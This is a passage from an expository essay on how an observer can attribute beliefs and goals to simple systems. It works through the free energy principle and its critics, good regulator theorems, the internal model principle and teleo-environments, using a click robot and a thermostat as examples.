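F = D(q(h) ‖ p(h | s)) − ln p(s).

The divergence D is zero when the belief equals the exact posterior and positive otherwise. The second term does not depend on q, so a system that minimises F over its internal states reaches the best approximation to the posterior that those states allow. In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, McGregor and colleagues let the theorist attribute both the belief and the model, and find that the analysis doesn't need the environment's actual dynamics. On this approach, the counter that sticks at 10 could count as a good approximate reasoner, provided long runs of clicks from one side are rare. After 30 right clicks followed by 15 left ones, it would be at −5 instead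 of 15, and the attributed belief would favour the wrong side.

Karl Friston's free energy principle goes further, and derives the belief map from the real dynamics of the agent and its environment together. It divides the whole system into internal states, external states and a boundary between them, called a Markov blanket, which consists of sensory and active states. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) defines sensory states as the blanket states that external states directly influence, and active states as the rest. The system must have a steady state, meaning long-run probabilities that do not change with time. In that steady state the blanket must separate inside from outside:

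p(x, y | s, a) = p(x | s, a) p(y | s, a).

The belief map is built from averages. In a thermostat with a bending metal strip, for example, the bend is the internal state, the temperature of the air touching the device is the sensory state, and the temperature across the room is the external state. Suppose that when the nearby air is at 20 °C, the bend averages 4 mm and the temperature across the room averages 18 °C, and that when the nearby air is at 22 °C, the averages are 5 mm and 20 °C. The synchronisation map then pairs 4 mm with 18 °C and 5 mm with 20 °C, and the belief assigned to a 4 mm bend is a bell curve centred on 18 °C. The construction fails if two sensory states have the same average bend but different average temperatures across the room.

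The observer doesn't choose p or o here, but must know the long-run statistics of the device's internals and of the world outside it. Someone with only a record of behaviour knows neither. Some agents also lack a steady state. For example, the click robot's count grows without limit if three-quarters of the clicks come from the right forever.

Virgo and colleagues find the same ingredients in the principle as in their own theory: a machine, a model and a belief map. Their approach separates the attributed model from the real environment, which they consider an advantage, partly because it removes the need for a steady state. They do not know whether the principle also obeys a consistency equation. If it does, the equation would have to be one for approximate inference.

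### Does the mathematics deliver beliefs?

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that the literature used two definitions of a blanket. One requires that internal and external states influence each other only through the blanket. The other is the statistical condition above. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, connects the two, treating sparse influences as a basis for independence and vice versa. Biehl and colleagues give four-variable linear systems that satisfy each definition without the other. Internal and external states that influence each other only through the blanket can still be dependent given its present state, because both can retain effects of earlier blanket states that can't be recovered from the present one.

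Biehl and colleagues also challenge the central lemma of the original argument, which holds that the motion of the internal and active states can be rewritten as a descent on free energy, using some belief that depends only on the internal state. They construct systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket but have no such belief. Even where one exists, it need not resemble the correct posterior. The divergence between the two can be arbitrarily large and yet not vary with the internal and active states. Its gradient with respect to those states is then zero, so the original proof was wrong to infer from a zero gradient that the divergence was at its minimum of zero.

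Later versions attach the belief to the most probable internal state given the blanket, and the counterexamples do not affect them. Biehl and colleagues call this a different proposal with a problem of its own. The most probable internal state is a function of the sensory and active states, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the internal states rather than to the blanket. By definition, once the blanket's present state is known, the internal state gives no further information about the outside. The click robot's count is useful because it does give further information. At counts of 1 and 5 the latest click and the present turn may be the same, yet the higher count is better evidence about where the source is. An agent whose memory holds information about the world that its present inputs and actions do not provide fails to meet the statistical condition at a single moment.

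The main reply was to narrow the claim. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) say that the principle covers only blankets that arise from sparse coupling, in which few parts of a system influence each other directly. They admit that early formulations did not make this explicit, and hold that the counterexamples count against one way of writing the equations but not against the lemma's assumptions.

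The dispute then turned to how common suitable systems are. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues studied weakly coupled linear systems. The principle requires that circulating motion, which moves a system between equally probable states, does not link external states with the others. Even with very weak coupling, Aguilera and colleagues could remove this link only by cutting parts of the sensorimotor loop, and the remaining loop was highly symmetric. They concluded that the required assumptions hold in a very narrow range of cases and exclude many structures common in biology. In response, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) argues that the assumptions are easier to meet if the circulating motion is local, so that the coupling between two states depends on no third state. Systems spread out in space with short-range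 interactions may tend to meet this condition.

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested a system of that kind, a simulated chemical reaction whose spots grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson took the average concentration of one chemical inside each spot and in a ring just outside it, and used the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket. If the blanket worked, the inside and outside would be statistically independent once the flow was known. Instead, conditioning on the flow raised their dependence from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (a unit of information). Pearson attributes this to the flow reflecting the difference between the two sides, so that once the flow is known, one side's concentration gives information about the other's. Using the concentration at the edge as the blanket lowered the dependence by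 only about a fifth.

A band of the surrounding field about one spot radius thick did separate the spot from what lay beyond. Pearson points out that any short-range field would do the same, so the separation is not evidence of inference. The test doesn't rule out every blanket in the system, but short-range forces evidently don't guarantee one at the edge where an observer would naturally draw it.

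### Maps and territories

An observer might keep redrawing the boundary until some version works. Raja and colleagues (2021) call this the "Markov blanket trick", and Pearson summarises their charge that choosing the partition after the fact lets any dynamics be described as inference, which makes the principle hard to falsify. They also argue that some interesting systems have no blanket and so fall outside its scope. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts their argument as valid but rejects one of its premises. The two complaints depend on opposite standards for blankets, since a loose standard makes the principle apply almost everywhere and a strict one makes it fail in cases its supporters care about.

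A related complaint is that the principle's supporters confuse map and territory, treating inference as something physical systems do when it is only part of the scientist's description. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that supporters don't confuse the two models involved. The scientist's model of the system describes the system as having its own model of its surroundings. In their phrase, the principle maps "that part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map". They add that anything that estimates the parameters of a probability distribution performs Bayesian inference by definition, whatever one thinks of the word "belief".

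The reply answers the charge of confusion, but it makes beliefs easy to attribute. Ramstead and colleagues accept that on this reading coupled systems model each other in a very trivial sense, and that most things behave like maps at some level of description. Calling both a robot's beliefs and a warm stone's state estimators does little to explain how they differ. Ramstead and colleagues also argue that the principle gives the best possible model of such systems, because it is equivalent to choosing the least committal probabilities that fit the known constraints. Even if they are right, this is a reason to model a system that way and does not show that the system contains beliefs.

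Virgo and colleagues suggest a possible compromise, which is to treat the consistent model closest to the true environment as the best one to attribute. For the click robot this would mean setting p to the actual share of clicks that come from the source's side, so the observer would have to measure the room. If someone carried the robot from an echoing hall where p is 0.6 into a quiet one where it is 0.9, the confidence assigned to a count of 1 would rise from 60% to 90%, although nothing in the robot had changed.

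## What success at a task lets an observer attribute

An observer who measures the room can also tell whether the agent performs its task well. The belief maps described so far do not depend on task performance. An agent whose attributed beliefs update perfectly can still fail at every task, because the attributed model may be wrong or the agent may act badly on it. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, started from success and argued that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it.

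### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, gave this claim its best-known form. In their setup, a system is in state y, a regulator takes an action a, and y and a together determine an outcome z. A regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of z as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

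Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal probability, and a heater can be on or off. On a cold day, the room reaches 20 °C with the heater on and 10 °C with it off. On a mild day, it reaches 30 °C with the heater on and 20 °C with it off. A regulator that turns the heater on exactly when the weather is cold always gets 20 °C, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero.

Conant and Ashby prove that an optimal regulator never produces two different outcomes from the same system state. If it did, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two was more common overall. It may still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome. If the room has a gas heater and an electric heater of equal power, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them on cold days is also optimal. Removing all such random choices leaves an optimal regulator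 whose action is a function of the system's state, a = h(y). Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and they count it as a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping h".

Their title claims much more. The coin-tossing regulator is optimal but is not a model in this sense, and Conant and Ashby concede that such regulators exist, calling them unnecessarily complex. The function h can also be constant. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a simplest optimal regulator, but it hardly models where the hole is. Entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a heater that kept a room at exactly 45 °C all year would count as perfect. As Virgo and colleagues note, John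 Baez and John Wentworth had already pointed out in blog posts that the theorem doesn't establish what the paper's title claims.

The proof also assumes that the regulator responds directly to y, as if it could see the whole system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops this assumption. If a regulator sees only part of the system, achieves the lowest possible entropy and has no unnecessary complexity, it takes the same action after any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the system's state. It therefore behaves like a regulator that calculates those probabilities and acts on them alone. The post stresses that this result concerns inputs and outputs, and that any internal structure compatible with them is possible.

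Most thermostats measure the room they heat, so their readings depend on their own earlier actions. This makes them an awkward case for these theorems. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the thermostat fit by treating it as a device that measures random fluctuations in the temperature outside. Conant and Ashby call regulation based on the room's own temperature "error control" and consider it primitive, because the regulator responds only after something has gone wrong. They give the example of a cow, whose brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat if its blood cools. Usually the cow's skin detects cold air first, and the cow responds before its blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that detect the cause of a disturbance, as the skin does.

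### A thermostat that keeps its room in range

A 2025 theorem by Virgo and colleagues applies to any deterministic agent in a sensorimotor loop, including one that controls by error. It requires only a description of the agent, a description of the environment and a goal. The environment is again the sensorimotor loop's rule e : Y × A → Y × S.

Suppose a room gets 1 degree warmer at each step while its heater is on and 1 degree cooler while it is off. The thermostat's only state is "on" or "off", and its action is to run the heater or not. The sensor reports the new temperature as cold (20 °C or below), hot (24 °C or above) or middle. A cold reading switches the heater on, a hot reading switches it off, and a middle reading changes nothing. Written out,

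e(y, on) = (y + 1, reading at y + 1) and e(y, off) = (y − 1, reading at y − 1).

The observer then chooses a good set G, which contains every acceptable combination of agent state and environment state. Here it contains all temperatures from 19 °C to 25 °C, with the heater on or off. Because G includes agent states, the goal can also concern the agent itself, as when an animal regulates its own body temperature. An observer who cannot see inside the animal would have trouble checking whether it meets such a goal.

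An agent is a good regulator if the observer can find a regulating set R. This is a non-empty set of combinations that lies inside G and is forward-closed, meaning that if the agent and environment are in R at one step, they are still in R at the next.

If the heater is on at 20 °C, the room warms one degree at a time to 24 °C, where the hot reading switches the heater off. The room then cools one degree at a time to 20 °C, where the heater comes on again. This cycle repeats forever, so its eight combinations of temperature and heater state (on from 20 to 23 °C, off from 21 to 24 °C) form a regulating set.

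The largest regulating set has the heater on from 19 to 24 and off from 20 to 25. It leaves out "on at 25" and "off at 19" because the next step would take the room to 26 and 18 respectively. This thermostat has nine regulating sets, and each contains the original eight combinations because the loop always ends up cycling through them.

### Turning a regulating set into beliefs

To get a belief map from a regulating set, the observer lists the environment states that R pairs with each state of the agent:

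ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

With the smallest regulating set, "on" stands for the belief that the temperature is between 20 and 23, and "off" for the belief that it is between 21 and 24. With the largest, the ranges are 19 to 24 for "on" and 20 to 25 for "off". These beliefs are possibilistic, meaning that each is a set of states the agent is taken to consider possible, without probabilities.

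Such beliefs need their own rule for updating. Suppose someone knows only that the environment is in one of the states in a set B. They take action a and receive sensor value s. The environment's new state must then be in the set

update(B, a, s) = { y′ : (y′, s) = e(y, a) for some y in B }.

In other words, they work out where each possible state would have led and discard any that would have given a different reading. Virgo and colleagues then allow the person to forget some of what they have learned by adopting a larger set. A belief map is consistent if, for every agent state x and sensor value s,

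update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

As before, r and u are the agent's readout and update, while e belongs to the attributed model. If the attributed beliefs rule out a sensor value, the updated set is empty and the condition holds automatically.

For the smallest regulating set, there are four possible updates to check.

| Heater | Belief before | Reading | Temperatures still possible | Heater next | Belief after |
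|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 20 to 23 | middle | 21, 22, 23 | on | 20 to 23 |
| on | 20 to 23 | hot | 24 | off | 21 to 24 |
| off | 21 to 24 | middle | 21, 22, 23 | off | 21 to 24 |
| off | 21 to 24 | cold | 20 | on | 20 to 23 |

All four pass, but only because the definition allows information to be lost. Someone who believed "20 to 23" could work out from a hot reading that the temperature is now exactly 24. The thermostat's next state is "off", which stands for "21 to 24", so the exact value is lost. A person who remembered that value could track the temperature to the degree from then on, but the thermostat can't because it has only one "off" state for the whole time the room is cooling.

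The beliefs from the largest set pass as well. If the heater is on and the reading is hot, the temperature could be 24 or 25, both within "20 to 25". If the heater is off and the reading is cold, it could be 19 or 20, both within "19 to 24".

Without forgetting, no belief map with non-empty beliefs would work for this thermostat and this model. For example, after a middle reading with the heater on, every temperature the agent considered possible rises by 1, but the agent's state, and therefore its belief, stays the same. Allowing the agent to forget lets an observer interpret a device too simple to update exactly, as free energy does for probabilistic beliefs.

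The belief map passed these checks because of a lemma that Virgo and colleagues prove for every agent. A set R is forward-closed if and only if the belief map it defines is consistent, with the environment itself as the attributed model. The proof mostly consists of writing the same condition in two ways. If R is forward-closed, then whenever y is in ψ(x), the next environment state y′ is in ψ(x′), where x′ is the agent's next state. Consistency requires the same thing, since y′ is one of the states that remain possible after the update.

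In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling defined what a machine knows in much the same way in their theory of situated automata. By their definition, a machine in a given internal state knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the machine is in that state. If the eight combinations are the only possible ones, the thermostat knows that the room is below 24 °C whenever the heater is on. The designer, who understands both the machine and its environment, works out what the machine knows. The machine doesn't have to store a sentence or symbol expressing the fact. Unlike the beliefs that Virgo and colleagues attribute, this kind of knowledge can't be false as long as the designer is right about which situations are possible.

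### The equivalence

Consistent beliefs alone do not make an agent successful. Virgo and colleagues therefore add a normative map φ, which gives the environment states that satisfy the agent's goal when it is in state x:

φ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in G }.

For the thermostat, φ is "19 to 25" in both states. An agent is a subjective good regulator if its belief map is consistent, if ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every state x, and if at least one state has a non-empty belief. The agent therefore always believes that its goal is satisfied, and because its beliefs are consistent, it will still believe this after any sensor value it considers possible.

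The main theorem is that an agent counts as a good regulator for a given G and R exactly when it counts as a subjective one under the maps φ and ψ built from those sets, with the environment as its model. The three conditions in each definition match. R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent, R is inside G exactly when every belief is within the goal, and R is non-empty exactly when some belief is non-empty. So if an agent can keep its environment in range, an observer can always interpret it as having a model of that environment and acting successfully on its beliefs.

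The definition covers only staying in range, not reaching it. If someone leaves a window open and the room falls to 10 °C, this thermostat will warm it again once the window is shut. But the beliefs about temperature attributed to the thermostat are false until the room is back in range.

### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues' theorem lets an observer attribute a model to every good regulator, even though many robots and simulated creatures do their tasks with no apparent model. Their example is a doorstop, which has one state, one action and one possible input. If it keeps the door open, it is a good regulator, so the observer can interpret it as believing that the door is in one of the states in R. This belief never changes, and it remains consistent because if the door is in R now, it will still be in R at the next step.

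This interpretation is trivial because nothing in the attributed model depends on what the doorstop is doing, however complicated the observer makes the model. The authors conclude that the interpretation is valid but not worth taking seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs have to change with the evidence for the case to be solved. They expect most of the supposed counterexamples to fall between these extremes.

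The thermostat is closer to the doorstop than to the detective, but its beliefs are not trivial. Suppose "on" and "off" both stood for the same set of temperatures. For the belief to remain consistent, that set would have to include the temperatures 1 degree above and 1 degree below each of its members. It would then contain every temperature, so it could not lie within 19 to 25. In general, if the goal concerns only the environment, a constant belief can satisfy it only if there is some set of good states that the environment never leaves, whichever of its usual actions the agent takes. An observer learns little about an agent from its success at such a task. The thermostat's success is better evidence, because either action would take the temperature out of range if it went on too long.

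But beliefs that differ between two states may still be nearly trivial, and Virgo and colleagues offer no measure of how far an interpretation is from trivial. They write that much remains to be said about "intertwinedness", the degree to which a task depends on feedback between the agent and its environment, and suggest that numerical scores might one day rank the observer's choices. Without such a score, an observer can't use the theorem to distinguish an agent that knows a lot about its environment from one that barely needs to know anything.

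### What the observer has supplied

Virgo and colleagues list the choices an observer must make to apply their theorem: where the agent ends, what it is trying to do, and how it is achieving this. The observer makes the last choice by picking a regulating set. Picking the largest set instead of the smallest changed the belief attributed to the thermostat from "20 to 23" to "19 to 24", although the device and the room stayed the same.

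The goal also affects what success lets an observer attribute. If the good set ran from 0 °C to 40 °C, the largest regulating set would give the vague beliefs "0 to 39" and "1 to 40". If the good set ran only from 21 to 23, there would be no regulating set, because the loop always eventually reaches 20 and 24. The thermostat would no longer be a good regulator, although the beliefs "20 to 23" and "21 to 24" would still be consistent. These narrow beliefs depend on how the device and the room interact, and the goal only determines whether holding them counts as success.

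The theorem also applies to any environment in which the agent would succeed, including an imaginary one. The same thermostat would stay in range in a better insulated room whose temperature moved half a degree per step, and there "on" would mean "20 to 23.5". An observer could attribute this model to the thermostat even while it was heating the original room. An agent's success in its real environment therefore lets an observer attribute an accurate model to it, but doesn't rule out inaccurate ones.

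Finally, as with the two-tally machine, the beliefs an observer can attribute depend on which states the observer can distinguish. Suppose another thermostat behaved identically but also counted the steps since it last switched, without ever using the count. An observer who could see the count could interpret "on, two steps since switching" as the belief that the temperature is exactly 22. An observer who reconstructed the states from behaviour would find only "on" and "off", and could attribute no belief more precise than a range of four temperatures.

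### The internal model principle

A related result in control theory is the internal model principle. The usual version, given in *The Internal Model Principle*, is that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. The paper describes this as a sentence "where every word needs a footnote". Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) spell out the principle's assumptions in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*.

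The system has three parts: an environment that produces disturbances and is affected by nothing else, a plant to be controlled, and a controller that can observe the plant completely. From any starting point, the system must eventually enter a set of target states and stay there. Once the system is in that set, the controller's next state must depend only on the controller's present state.

Under these assumptions, the controller becomes a simplified copy of the whole system. There is a function μ from system states w to controller states such that

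μ(next state of w) = next state of μ(w).

The principle implies a copy of the environment alone only under the further assumption that each environment state occurs with only one state of the plant and controller. Baltieri and colleagues call this assumption strong and hard to motivate.

For example, a street lamp might have to be lit from 18:00 to 6:00. Its controller adjusts a 24-hour clock until the lamp comes on at the right time, then lets the clock run. If the environment's state is the hour and the day of the week, μ keeps the hour and drops the day. Applying μ before or after moving on an hour gives the same result.

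Baltieri and colleagues define beliefs by inverting μ, so that the belief for a controller state is the set of all system states that μ maps to it. When the clock shows 18:00, the controller is taken to believe that it is 18:00 on one of the seven days. They prove that such beliefs always update consistently in a possibilistic version of Bayesian filtering. However, the beliefs are very limited, because observations never affect them and no two of them overlap.

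The thermostat does not meet the principle's conditions, because it always responds to its sensor. Even when the room is in range, "on" is sometimes followed by "on" and sometimes by "off", depending on the reading. Its beliefs also overlap, since both allow 22 °C. Baltieri and colleagues mention a similar failure in controllers that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error. The 2025 good regulator theorem does not require any of these assumptions, so it can apply to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

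Thobani objects that even where the principle applies, its idea of a model is too permissive. As a bicycle rides over rough ground, the length of its suspension spring follows the height of the terrain, and Thobani shows that the spring can meet the formal criteria for a model. But the spring matches the terrain only because the ground is pushing on it at that moment. It can't be used to predict or simulate the ground ahead.

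The problem remains even if the controller must be cut off from the environment. Thobani describes a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws a rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and later waves do not affect it. If the rock also contains a natural clock, such as a regular pattern of radioactive emissions, someone could work out the height of every later wave from the rock's position and the clock, and could group the rock's states so that they mirror the waves perfectly. Thobani argues that the rock still has no model, because a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour, and nothing uses this match.

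The spring also makes it hard to separate models from doorstops by whether their beliefs change. An observer could read each length of the spring as a belief about the height of the ground, and this belief would change with every bump. Virgo and colleagues can accept this interpretation because they attribute beliefs from outside and do not claim that the spring uses them. Thobani's requirement concerns how the states work inside the agent, which the theorem does not address.

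### Measuring a model in bits

In Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, having a model is a matter of degree. Ruffini describes the world and the regulator as computer programs and uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. The shared information between the world and the regulator is

M = K(world) + K(regulator) − K(world and regulator together).

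If M is positive, knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world, and Ruffini counts this as containing a model. The regulator is good if the world's output is simpler with it than without it. The improvement is

Δ = K(output without regulator) − K(output with regulator).

Ruffini's main result limits how probable any particular pair of world and regulator can be, given the output and assuming that shorter programs are more likely in advance:

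P(world, regulator | output) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this limit.

This approach doesn't require perfect regulation or any goal beyond simplicity, but it does require comparing the output with the regulator on and off. In the thermostat example, the room gets 1 degree colder at every step when the heater is off, which is at least as easy to describe as the cycle between 20 and 24. Δ is therefore close to zero or negative, even though the thermostat does its job perfectly. Ruffini advises choosing an output that is not already simple without the regulator, such as the temperature of a room exposed to changeable weather. No program can calculate K exactly, so an observer would have to estimate it, for example from the size of compressed files.

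Ruffini concludes that a large improvement makes low shared information exponentially unlikely. But the limit applies to one pair of regulator and system at a time, and there may be a great many pairs. Suppose a machine emits a long string of random digits, but only zeros while a button is held down. A brick on the button produces a huge improvement, Δ, yet shares almost no information with the machine. This is because the shared information, M, can't be much larger than the length of the regulator's own program, and a program for "keep pressing" is very short. Any particular machine of this kind is improbable, but there is one for every possible string of digits, and their combined probability need not be small.

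## Inferring goals and beliefs together

An observer who thinks the click robot wants to face the source will conclude that it expects most clicks to come from the source's side, while one who thinks it wants to avoid the source will conclude that it expects most clicks from the opposite side. If p = 1/4, a count of 1 would make the robot only 25% confident that the source is on the right, so it would turn right to avoid the source. The two observers predict the same turn after every sequence of clicks, so no experiment with clicks can settle their disagreement.

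Someone who knew what the robot wanted could narrow down what it believed, and vice versa, but an observer with only the policy knows neither. McGregor and colleagues therefore attribute both at once.

### Environments with a success signal

In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the theorist imagines connecting the agent's policy, represented as a transducer, to an environment. This attributed environment is also a transducer, which takes in actions and outputs sensor values. At each step it also outputs a signal, either "success" or "nothing". The agent never receives this signal, which exists only in the theorist's description. McGregor and colleagues call such an environment a teleo-environment. It covers both what the agent believes about the world and what it is trying to do, which they say can't easily be separated.

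The attributed goal is to make success happen at least once, and further successes count for nothing. A theorist may attribute the environment E to an agent with policy π if π is optimal for E, meaning that for every policy π′

P(at least one success | π, E) ≥ P(at least one success | π′, E).

For the click robot, success could mean facing the source when a photographer takes a single picture, at a random moment that the robot cannot detect. The source stays on one side, each click has a 3/4 chance of coming from that side, and the odds that the source is on the right start at 0.9. The best policy is always to face the more probable side. The odds are 0.9 at a count of 0 and 2.7 at a count of 1, so the best policy is to turn left at 0 and right at 1. The robot does this, so the attribution is permissible.

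Now suppose that success means facing away from the source, that each click has only a 1/4 chance of coming from its side, and that the starting odds are 1/0.9. This description differs from the previous one only in which side the observer calls the source's. For any series of actions, the clicks and successes have the same probabilities as before. A teleo-environment consists only of these probabilities, so wanting to reach the source and wanting to avoid it are the same attribution in this framework. An observer who wants to distinguish them must connect "the source" to something else the robot could detect, for example by giving it a camera that can see the loudspeaker.

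Even in this framework, the same behaviour can fit a different goal. Success could mean that the next click after the picture comes from the side the robot is facing. The same policy would be best, because the next click will probably come from the side where the source probably is. But the robot's goal would then be to predict clicks rather than to locate their source.

There is also an environment in which success never happens, which McGregor and colleagues call "doom". Every policy there has a success probability of zero and is therefore optimal, so every system has at least one permissible attribution. A stricter test is whether the policy is *uniquely* optimal, in which case the attributed environment determines exactly what the agent will do. The photographer passes this test, since any policy that ever turned differently from the robot would be less likely to succeed.

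### Every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for something

The stricter test excludes very little. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. For each policy, the proof constructs an environment that produces sensor values completely at random and gives a success with probability 3/4 at each step. If the agent ever takes an action that the policy would not have taken, the environment turns into doom.

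An agent that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually, since its chance of having had no success after k steps is (1/4)ᵏ. Any other policy has some chance of failing. For example, a robot might behave like the click robot except that it turns left if the first click comes from the right. The first click comes from the right with probability 1/2. The robot has one chance to succeed before it hears the click and another as it makes the wrong turn, and it fails both times with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Its probability of never succeeding is therefore 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32.

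Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 could replace 3/4. If success were certain at some step, the agent could do anything afterwards without affecting its chances, and many policies would be equally good. The sensor values have to be random for a similar reason. If some value could never occur, a wrong response to it would carry no penalty.

Policies that involve chance are never uniquely optimal. If a robot tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its success probability is halfway between theirs, so one of them must do at least as well as the coin toss. McGregor and colleagues show that any random policy can be broken down into other policies in this way. The policies that a goal and beliefs can single out are therefore exactly the deterministic ones.

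They describe this as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means an observer can't test whether a system is an agent by looking for distinctive behaviour. A clockwork toy is deterministic, so it is the unique best performer at some task, just as the click robot is. This is a problem for the standard definition used in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, under which a system such as a thermostat is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. If any teleo-environment can supply the goal, then every deterministic system has one, and the goal condition doesn't exclude any of them.

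The theorem does not rule out a test that limits which environments count. In the testing environment, the clicks carry no information, and the robot believes only that it must do exactly what it does or have no chance of success. The observer has to write down the whole policy before writing down this belief, so the belief can't help to explain or predict the policy. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an attribution would rarely, if ever, be useful, but they acknowledge that nothing in their framework ranks it below a more natural one such as the photographer. Dennett held that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others, and they call this the crucial missing component of their work.

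### Value-laden filtering

An attribution made at one moment should still make sense at the next. The observer had to check this separately with the belief maps described earlier. Here it follows from optimality, though the update differs slightly from the usual one.

McGregor and colleagues give an example in which an agent succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, it enters situation X, where only action A will bring another success. If it fails, it enters situation Y, where only action B will bring success. The agent can't sense which situation it is in. Suppose the right action always works. If the agent now chooses A, its probability of succeeding at least once is 0.9, because A works only in X, where the agent has already succeeded. If it chooses B, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. So B is the best choice for an agent that aims to succeed at least once, even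 though it is probably in X.

By ordinary Bayesian updating, the agent should be 90% confident that it is in X. An agent that held this belief and simply tried to succeed from now on would choose A. To get B, the observer can instead update the attributed belief as if the agent had also learned that it had not yet succeeded:

p(h | s, no success) = p(h | s) p(no success | h, s) / p(no success | s).

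An agent in X has certainly succeeded already, so assuming that the agent has not yet succeeded reduces the probability of X to zero, and the agent counts as certain that it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. The agent has received no information that it has not yet succeeded, and nine times out of ten that information would be false. The update still gives the right action because the agent's choice matters only if it has not yet succeeded.

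They prove that if a policy is optimal for an environment, then after any action and sensor value, the rest of the policy is optimal for the environment updated in this way. The reasoning is the same as for Richard Bellman's principle in dynamic programming. If another continuation were better, the agent could have been more successful overall by following the original policy up to that point and then switching. The updated environment is always one of the permissible attributions for the agent at the later time, but there are usually many others, so the theorem doesn't uniquely identify the agent's beliefs.

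The observer can also assume that the agent updates its beliefs in the ordinary way, and attribute a different goal to it. McGregor and colleagues modify the attributed environment so that success can happen only once, which leaves every policy's chance of at least one success unchanged. In the example, an agent with this goal can be 90% confident that it is in X and still choose B, because no action has any value in X. An observer who sees the agent choose B can therefore say either that it is sure it is in Y, or that it thinks it is probably in X but cares only about what happens in Y.

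### Varying the stakes

So far the observer has watched the agent pursue one fixed goal. An older idea is to offer the agent bets. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they will bet on it. In 1954 Leonard Savage gave conditions under which a person's choices determine both the probabilities they assign to events and how much they value each outcome.

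The original click robot would ignore a bet, so imagine another that keeps the same count but also registers the stakes. An experimenter offers it R units of battery charge if it turns right and the source is on the right, and L units if it turns left and the source is on the left. A wrong turn earns nothing. Let k be the value of a unit of charge when the source is on the right, divided by its value when the source is on the left. The robot maximises expected value, so it turns right when

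o (p/(1−p))ⁿ × k > L/R.

For each count, the experimenter can find the stake ratio L/R at which the robot switches. Suppose the ratios are 1, 3 and 9 at counts of 0, 1 and 2. Each ratio is three times the one before, so p/(1−p) = 3 and p = 3/4. These ratios give a single value of p, whereas the robot's turns under one fixed goal were compatible with many.

But the starting level shows only that o × k = 1. The robot may consider both sides equally likely and value charge equally on both. Or it may begin with odds of 1/3 that the source is on the right and value charge three times as much there, perhaps because the right side of the room is colder and drains its battery. A belief about the bet could have the same effect as k. If the robot expected the experimenter to reward every correct right turn but only one correct left turn in three, it would also behave as if k were 3.

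Even the estimate of p assumes that two units of charge are worth twice as much to the robot as one. If value instead grows as the square of the stake, the robot compares its odds with (L/R)², and each extra click multiplies the ratio at which it switches by the square root of p/(1−p). A robot with p = 0.9 would then switch at the same ratios, because p/(1−p) is 9, and the square root of 9 is 3. All of the following robots switch at 1, 3 and 9.

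| Chance that a click comes from the source's side (p) | Prior odds of "right" (o) | Relative value of charge on the right (k) | Value of x units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | x |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 3 | x |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | x² |
| about 0.63 | 1 | 1 | √x |

Ramsey's method measures value first. The experimenter needs an event that the robot does not care about in itself, such as whether a lamp comes on. If the robot never minds which prize goes with "on" and which with "off", it must consider the two outcomes equally likely. The experimenter can then offer 1 unit of charge if the lamp comes on and 7 if it stays off, and find the smallest guaranteed amount the robot would accept instead. A robot for which value is proportional to charge will accept 4 units, while one that values charge by its square will require 5, because (1² + 7²)/2 = 5². This distinguishes p = 0.75 from p = 0.9, provided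 the robot values charge in the same way when betting on the lamp and on the source.

### When value depends on the state of the world

No choice of stakes will separate o from k. The robot's choices depend on the probability of each state multiplied by the value of an outcome in that state, and the observer can always move a factor from one to the other. For any positive weights w(h), replace the probabilities P(h) and values u(h, z) of each outcome z with

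P′(h) = P(h) w(h) / Σ P(h′) w(h′) and u′(h, z) = u(h, z) / w(h).

Every expected value changes by the same constant factor, so the agent makes the same choices. Giving the robot more evidence doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either, because each right click multiplies the odds by 3 whether they started at 1 or at 1/3.

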